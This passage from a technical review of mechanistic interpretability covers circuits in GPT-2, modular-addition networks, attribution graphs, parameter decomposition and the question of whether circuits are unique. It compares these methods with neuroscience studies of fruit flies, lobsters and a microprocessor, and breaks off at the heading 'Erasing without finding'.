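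Still, the circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds "Mary" by rejecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. (They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.)

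### Addition on a circle

A computation can be compact without being confined to a few heads or neurons. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds two numbers by rotation. It computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and combines them with identities such as

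cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all the others. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding the scores for the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only 1.4.

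The computation is spread over most of the MLP block, where 433 of the 512 neurons each closely follow a formula with a single frequency. Yet the output weights use essentially only ten directions in these neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only these directions halved the network's already tiny error, while removing them made it perform worse than random guessing.

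They could also follow the circuit as it formed. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. The rotation method then developed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only as the memorised solution faded. In this small network, knowing the frequencies let them separate a general method from memorised answers in the same weights far more cleanly than anyone has managed in a language model.

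*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometry in another network, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of frequencies, and even the circuit, can change with the network's design and training.

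### Building an attribution graph

In the addition network, the useful directions turned out to be sines and cosines. Nobody has such a simple description of a large language model, so researchers use features that another network has learned. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts its output, again using only a few active features. In their version, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ is

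ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(j→ℓ) f(j), summed over layers j up to ℓ

where f(j) lists the strengths of the features at layer j, and D(j→ℓ) contains the weights from those features to layer ℓ.

Using these predictions in place of the MLP blocks gives a *replacement model*. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the difference between the original MLP outputs and the predictions as "error nodes", and copy the attention weights from the original model. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

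With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. If feature s has strength a and connects to feature t with weight w, it contributes a × w to t's input. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so a program removes the least important ones, and people group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

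*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

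The graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas features together activated "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also had direct positive connections to the "say Austin" features.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original.

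| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" features | "Say a capital" features weaken, but "Texas" features hardly change |
| Inhibit "say a capital" features | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" features and activate "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

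The last result is the best evidence for an intermediate step. The prompt still mentions Dallas, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". The experiment does not show how much the normal answer depends on the Texas step, because the changes were unnaturally strong. The researchers inhibited a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual strength, which does more than remove it, as in the experiments on entity cells.

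They also used the method to locate a computation at a particular token. The model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break altered the rhyme, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

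### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into how the model handled about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Because the researchers copy the attention weights from the original model, an attribution graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to a later token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 work by changing where other heads attend, so an attribution graph of that task would miss an essential step. A 2025 follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of research papers, added the computations that determine where heads attend, but it still lists many open questions about attention.

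The replacement model may also take different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence of one feature on another and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The predictions are therefore good enough to suggest experiments but not to make them unnecessary. When they changed an activation in both models, the results were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over further layers. Letting features write to many layers can also hide steps. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a layer-by-layer transcoder produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced it to features in the first layer. The length of a path in the graph is therefore a poor guide to the number of steps in the model.

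Each graph also covers only one prompt. A map of connections that held for all prompts would be more useful, but *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why it is hard to read. Features overlap in the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them without ever working together. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, anything that reads A also picks up −½ of B, even if A and B never occur together. The map would include that connection although it has no useful function.

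Other researchers have extended the method to models that process images as well as text (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) and to an image generator (*DifFRACT*, 2026). *DifFRACT* also checks the graphs by ablating features in the original model.

### Dividing the weights instead

Transcoders describe what passes through a network, but a lasting computation must be in the weights. In the small matrix of the first section, subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ removed one fact exactly, but finding that piece required knowing the key and the value. *Parameter decomposition* searches for such pieces without this knowledge. It writes each weight matrix as

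W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + a small remainder

and tries to make each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ, called a subcomponent, necessary for as few inputs as possible.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, did this for a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. For every token, a second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, as a number gᵢ from 0 to 1. The researchers should then be able to multiply that subcomponent by any number mᵢ between gᵢ and 1 without changing the model's prediction much. A subcomponent with gᵢ = 0 can therefore be kept, removed or partly removed.

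Removing all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents together can hide their individual effects. If one adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone changes the score by 5. Braun and colleagues therefore require the prediction to stay nearly the same under every permitted combination of ablations. They cannot try them all, so they use random combinations and *adversarial* ones, which an algorithm chooses to do as much damage as possible. They then adjust the decomposition and the estimates until even the adversarial combinations do little damage.

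According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the model's 24 weight matrices yielded about 10,000 subcomponents, which often became important in recognisable contexts. In one of the clearest results, a pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to the previous token, as the previous-token heads in GPT-2 do. This pair is spread over several heads, so ablating one head at a time would target the wrong unit.

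In another example, the researchers traced why the model predicts "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One route carries the information that the princess is female forward through attention. Another responds to "lost" and promotes pronouns that can follow it, including "her".

They also edited the weights directly. One subcomponent recognised the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". When they changed its output to promote the letter "o", the model completed emoticons as shocked faces. This is evidence of editable localisation for a small computation, since the lasting change was confined to one subcomponent and had few side effects. Ordinary further training still did somewhat better.

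The model is tiny by current standards, and Braun and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best definition of a simple subcomponent. Decomposing a full model also takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce this by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed or rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

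### Training a network with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they found the smallest circuit that performed well when the rest of the network was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

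One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value, to copy the type of mark. Each part's contribution to the answer is unusually easy to see.

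Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets. This happened in the sparse model and also in dense models of similar ability, so some findings about sparse models may apply to dense ones. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, which makes them impractical as leading models.

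In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have describable roles. They set one weight to zero, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing them, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. In a stricter test, the rule had to do well on average over ten further samples of text.

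| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on new text (%) | Passed the stricter test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same design. Under the stricter test, the share of weights that can be described is more than six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most of them depend on one or two neighbouring tokens.

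Some researchers now doubt that ordinary networks need to be untangled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 to design flaws rather than superposition. He reports that in newer designs of the same size, trained on the same data, at least 99% of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, a neuron with a clear description can still be part of a circuit with thousands of others.

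Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts. It now prioritises research that can help with safety problems within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

### The fruit fly's compass

The addition network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. A circuit in the fruit fly's brain does something similar with the direction the fly is facing. The network's circle exists only as directions in activation space, whereas the fly's is a physical ring of brain tissue called the ellipsoid body, in which each of roughly 50 "compass" neurons occupies a wedge.

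Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, recorded these neurons while flies walked on a ball in a virtual arena. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved around the ring as the fly turned. It still followed the fly's turns in darkness, although errors built up.

The wiring suggests how the patch moves. Compass neurons signal to two sets of "shifter" neurons, whose fibres return to the ring about an eighth of a turn away, clockwise for one set and anticlockwise for the other. When the fly walks straight ahead, the two sets balance. When it turns, one set becomes more active and pushes the patch round the ring. Researchers have since used electron microscopes to map this region synapse by synapse.

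Such a map, called a connectome, shows which cells connect and by how many synapses. It does not directly show how strong each synapse is, and researchers often have to infer whether it excites or inhibits from other evidence. This matters a great deal in a ring. If neighbouring neurons excite one another too weakly, a patch of activity will fade, and if inhibition is too weak, it will spread around the whole ring. The same diagram could fit both cases as well as a working compass. (An artificial network has the opposite drawback, because it has no visible ring or cell types to suggest how to divide it into parts.)

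Experimenters settled the question by disturbing the circuit. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) used light to create a new patch of activity elsewhere on the ring. The old patch disappeared, and the new one remained after the light went off. The ring can therefore hold a direction without continued stimulation, but only one at a time. In *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila*, Green, Adachi and colleagues (2017) stimulated the shifter neurons, and the patch moved as expected from the wiring. When they blocked these neurons, the compass no longer followed the fly's turns properly in the dark.

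The same landmark can correspond to different parts of the ring in different flies, and experiments published in 2019 showed that visual experience can change the correspondence within a single fly. So even when the circuit's wiring and function are known, an experimenter has to record from the individual fly while it is looking at its surroundings to find out which direction an active patch represents.

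## Is the circuit that is found the only one, and is it specific to its task?

Researchers find a circuit in a language model by selecting it from tens of thousands of possible connections, and another search might find a different circuit that does the job equally well. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, where parts outside their 26-head circuit could produce much of the model's preference for "Mary".

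Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers use. To find out whether explanations are identifiable, they trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate circuit.

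One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activation above ½ as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1½. Either interpretation is allowed if the rest of the circuit can be interpreted consistently with it.

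Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, including when the researchers swapped activations between inputs. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total. A perfect match on this causal test therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. But networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn many tasks. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in the experiment, so there are few inputs that could show an explanation is wrong.

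Having several explanations matters a great deal to someone who wants to know where a computation happens, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter for only predicting or controlling a network.

### Several circuits in one language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2. Their algorithm switches connections off until it finds a small set that can do the task with all the others set to zero. They ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of that size would. The researchers also found a circuit with three connections, and could still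 find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

They argue that this differs from self-repair, because the alternatives exist in the undamaged model. But they tested each circuit with the rest of the network switched off, so the tests do not show that the model uses both when it runs normally. Choosing among 32,500 switches is also a form of training, so the search may partly create a circuit rather than find one, much as a powerful probe can learn a task itself. When they removed either circuit, the model did no better than guessing between the two names, although more than 90% of the other circuit remained.

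Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran a smaller test without such a search. The questions required two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one, such as "France". This made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

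Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between the two sets of cases after seeing some of the results. When the model is less confident, a smaller change is enough to flip its answer. If "Paris" leads by 1.5 points and each neuron can reduce that lead by 1, any two of the neurons can change the answer. Finding two interchangeable subsets is then weak evidence for two separate mechanisms.

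### Circuits that only look specialised

Researchers often compare the circuits for two kinds of input and treat any difference as a sign that the model handles them differently. Makou and colleagues tested this assumption with a copying task. The model reads six words, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and should continue with the sixth. The task stays the same whether the words are common or rare.

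One study ran a standard search for circuits in five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. It used three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rarer words were larger. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, where 1 would mean identical circuits.

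The circuits for rare and common words were largely interchangeable, which suggests that the models have no special machinery for rare words. Connections found for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. (Those found in all five recovered only 14–71% across the five models.) When the researchers moved activations from a prompt with common words into one with rare words, or the reverse, the model gave the answer to the prompt the activations came from as often as it did when both prompts came from the same band.

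Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections were found in all three searches on the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used to find the others.

The way a circuit is tested can hide this variation. Suppose an attention head sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes two of those connections. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the two and replaces the other eight signals with those from a corrupted input. *Source-level* evaluation keeps all ten because the head belongs to the circuit. In the largest model, a circuit made of the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. According to Makou and colleagues, most studies of circuits use source-level evaluation or something like it. The test of the 26 heads in GPT-2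 was of this kind, since every head in the circuit kept all its connections.

Failing to find a difference is informative only if the method can detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, while removing the MLP blocks impaired recall but not copying. This double dissociation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

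The search then found clearly different circuits in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Connections found for only one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a difference as large as that between attention heads and MLP blocks. It could still miss a difference if rare words use the same connections at different token positions, or different features within the same component.

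Other circuits may not be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) varied seven choices that researchers make in such an analysis and reports that the resulting circuits did not function alike. Makou and colleagues mainly varied the words and kept the method fixed, so the two results are compatible.

### Is a circuit specific to its task?

A circuit that explains how a model does addition should appear on most addition problems, and removing it should harm addition more than other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

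For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this for components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons, and estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed.

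| Units | Method | Reuse (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks, although these blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. Two tasks can share a block without sharing any of its thousands of neurons. Removing many whole blocks may also damage the model so much that it fails at every task, which would make the gap between a circuit's own task and other tasks small wherever the computations were.

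Neuron circuits, by contrast, were more specific but less consistent. Their specificity fits Han and colleagues' finding that different domains rely on fairly separate neurons. The 3.9% reuse is above chance, since practically no neurons would appear in half of the examples if the neurons for each example were selected at random. Still, the reused neurons are only a small part of what the model uses for any one problem. In the one model tested, features from a sparse autoencoder were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

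There were exceptions. Removing the neurons found for the task with two names did not affect that task. For addition, the components not shared with another task's circuit were fairly specific. Removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

Component circuits depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who compared an EAP-IG circuit for addition with a relevance-patching circuit for logic could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

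Li and Subramani also suggest that shared components could be useful. A model that applies the same general operations to many problems may generalise better than one with separate components for each. In that case, the lack of specificity would reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the search.

A group of neurons can also pass the usual tests without holding any information about the question. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a model to choose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons mattered for new questions too. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. As in the earlier example of zero ablation,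 the model depended on the neurons' steady output, but they showed no sign of holding information about any particular capital.

### The lobster's stomach

*Degeneracy* is the biological term for different structures doing the same job. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* takes this definition from Edelman and Gally and distinguishes degeneracy from redundancy, in which the parts are identical.

A well-known example comes from a small cluster of neurons that controls part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Three types of neuron in the cluster fire repeatedly in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from no effect to overwhelming, which gave 20,250,000 combinations.

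They compared the simulated circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst. All 15 were within the normal range in 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%. These working circuits included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from the weakest to the strongest. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real animals, and exceeded a low value in only 0.1% of the working circuits. Comparing many working circuits shows which strengths are essential, which an experimenter could not learn by measuring one lobster.

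*Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) questioned whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits are built, since many combinations might work in a computer without ever occurring in an animal. But *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the relevant properties vary two- to sixfold in real animals. Crabs with different values of these properties all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, and the differences show only when conditions are so extreme that the rhythm breaks down. Circuits in a language model that seem interchangeable on ordinary prompts might likewise behave differently on unusual ones.

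The comparison with language models is limited because the neurons in the simulations have the same roles and possible connections each time, and only the neurons' properties and the connections' strengths vary. Researchers can therefore still say which cells produce the rhythm. Méloux and Chen's teams, however, found different sets of parts within a single network, which casts more doubt on the idea that a computation has a location.

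### Could the algorithm be stable?

One reply is that researchers should expect the algorithm to be stable, but not every connection. Makou and colleagues found some support for this. The copying circuits used the same two steps found in many other transformers, with previous-token heads followed by induction heads. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical attention pattern of induction heads had connections that appeared in every condition. The unstable connections more often involved heads with diffuse attention or heads that mostly attended to the start of the text.

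Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Individual components changed, but the algorithm remained much the same.

This does not fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who found more than one algorithm that fitted the same network. How stable an algorithm seems also depends on how much detail its description includes. For example, "find the repeated word and copy what followed" fits many circuits that would differ if we listed every signal. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues formally that an interpretation cannot be unique because it depends on the chosen level of abstraction. Conversely, Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues found that a name-mover head can keep its general role while carrying different signals for differently worded prompts.

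### Certifying a circuit

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee that a circuit does not depend on a few of the examples used to find it. They draw 1,000 random samples of these examples, leaving each one out with probability p, and run the search on every sample. They keep a unit only if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, and leave out units whose inclusion varies too much between samples.

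Suppose that p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, and someone adds one new example. In 60% of samples the new example is left out and makes no difference, so it can lower a unit's share by at most 40 percentage points. A unit that appeared in more than 95% of circuits will still appear in more than 55%. With r changes, a sample misses all of them with probability pʳ, so a unit keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

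With these settings, the guarantee covers only one change. Leaving out 99% of the examples each time would extend it to 59 changes, but the search would then work only with a very large set of examples.

On the task with two names, the certified circuit in GPT-2 Small had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary EAP-IG circuit and was equally accurate. In an image-recognition network, the circuit for digital watches included neurons that responded to hands and wrists, and certification removed them.

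The accuracy figures for images are less convincing. On one set of difficult pictures, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits are a poor description of how the network behaves on those pictures. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a digital watch circuit that always answered "digital watch" would have scored 100%.

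Hadad and colleagues provide a different kind of guarantee, proving that a given circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly. So far this works only for small models. Neither guarantee implies that a circuit is unique. EAP-IG and relevance patching could each produce a certified circuit for the same task, and the two circuits could have little in common.

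## Do the methods find the right place when it is known in advance?

Researchers can check whether a method finds the right answer by trying it on a system they already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) does this with the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console.

Engineers know how this chip works at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that control the other parts. Small stores called registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds them. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors well enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording studied the simulated chip the way neuroscientists study a brain, using the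 start-up of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which have no connection with any particular game, though someone who knew nothing about the chip might call a few of them "Donkey Kong transistors". For example, if starting one game involves a sum with a carried digit and starting the others does not, removing a transistor that handles carrying will stop only that game.

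Jonas and Kording's other analyses also found real patterns that explained little:

- *Tuning curves.* They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared the spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but the five examples they show have no direct role in setting it. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game.
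- *Wiring.* An algorithm sorted transistors into types by their connections. It picked out those that hold a stored state and those that mostly invert signals, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- *Influence between regions.* They tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. This correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the effect in the other direction.
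- *Activity of the whole chip.* They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory, but they did not show how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain in several ways. Neurons are far slower than transistors but work in parallel, and a typical neuron has many more inputs. Brains are also more robust to damage, and a large mammal's brain is much more specialised than this chip. In addition, the difference between the games is in the programs that the chip reads from memory, so no lesion to the processor could have located it. Brains, by contrast, have no known division between a processor and a stored program.

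In other respects the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor and no random noise, and an experimenter can record or remove any part of it. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, but they point out that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that needs only one operation. Their result shows that a part can be necessary for only one of the behaviours tested without being specialised for it, but it does not show that lesion studies of brains are wrong.

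### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

A trained language model is more like a brain than a microprocessor is, but nobody has a blueprint of one to check the methods against. Comparing two methods would show only whether they agree. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, therefore planted memories in places they chose.

They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had been trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model and picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the neurons in its MLP blocks. They trained only the output weights of those neurons until the copy had memorised the sentence, so the new memory had to depend on those weights.

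They then tested five ways of finding the neurons. One ranks neurons by the size of their contributions to the output, and another removes them one at a time. A third is integrated gradients, the method behind the "knowledge neurons" described earlier. The other two come from pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing parts they do not need. These multiply each neuron's activation by an adjustable number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and choose the numbers that minimise

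prediction error on the sentence + λ Σ mᵢ

The second term pushes every mᵢ towards zero, so only neurons that help the model recite the sentence should keep high values. One of the two methods, Hard Concrete, uses a more elaborate penalty that pushes each mᵢ close to either 0 or 1.

Chang and colleagues also applied the methods to passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, such as quotations, poems and software licences. Nobody knows where the models store these passages, so the experimenters removed the neurons each method selected and checked what the model forgot. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. In the first column, the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and each method was allowed to select 0.1%. In the other columns, the experimenters removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

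| Method | Planted neurons found (%) | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5 | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming (the other pruning method) | 35.4 | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Removing neurons one at a time | 14.3 | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8 | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Size of contribution | 7.5 | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

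All five methods did far better than chance, but the best missed more than half of the planted neurons. Integrated gradients found 54% of them in the smallest GPT-2 but only 14% in GPT-2 XL, so a method can be much less reliable in a larger model. The pruning methods probably did best because they evaluate all the neurons together, which matters when one neuron can substitute for another.

The scores may understate how well the methods work. Training changed all the chosen weights, but the model may not need all of them to recite the sentence, and missing an unneeded neuron is not a mistake. Chang and colleagues found some support for this when they planted sentences in 1% of the neurons instead of 0.1%, which gives the model more weights than it needs. Hard Concrete's score in GPT-2 XL fell to 29.7%, even though random guessing became ten times as successful.

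The methods that found the most planted neurons were also generally the best at making a model forget natural passages, so success with planted sentences seems to carry over. But no method isolated a single passage. In the largest model tested (6.9 billion parameters), removing the neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 58 points on the target passage and by 15 on other passages. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and the same happened among passages from Shakespeare, the Bible and other poetry. Either the method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. This test cannot show which, because the right neurons are not known in advance.

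The natural passages also seemed to be spread over many layers. Removing about 300 neurons from across 47 layers made the model forget a passage more than removing the same number from any single layer except layer 1, where the removal made it forget other passages too.

### Erasing without finding

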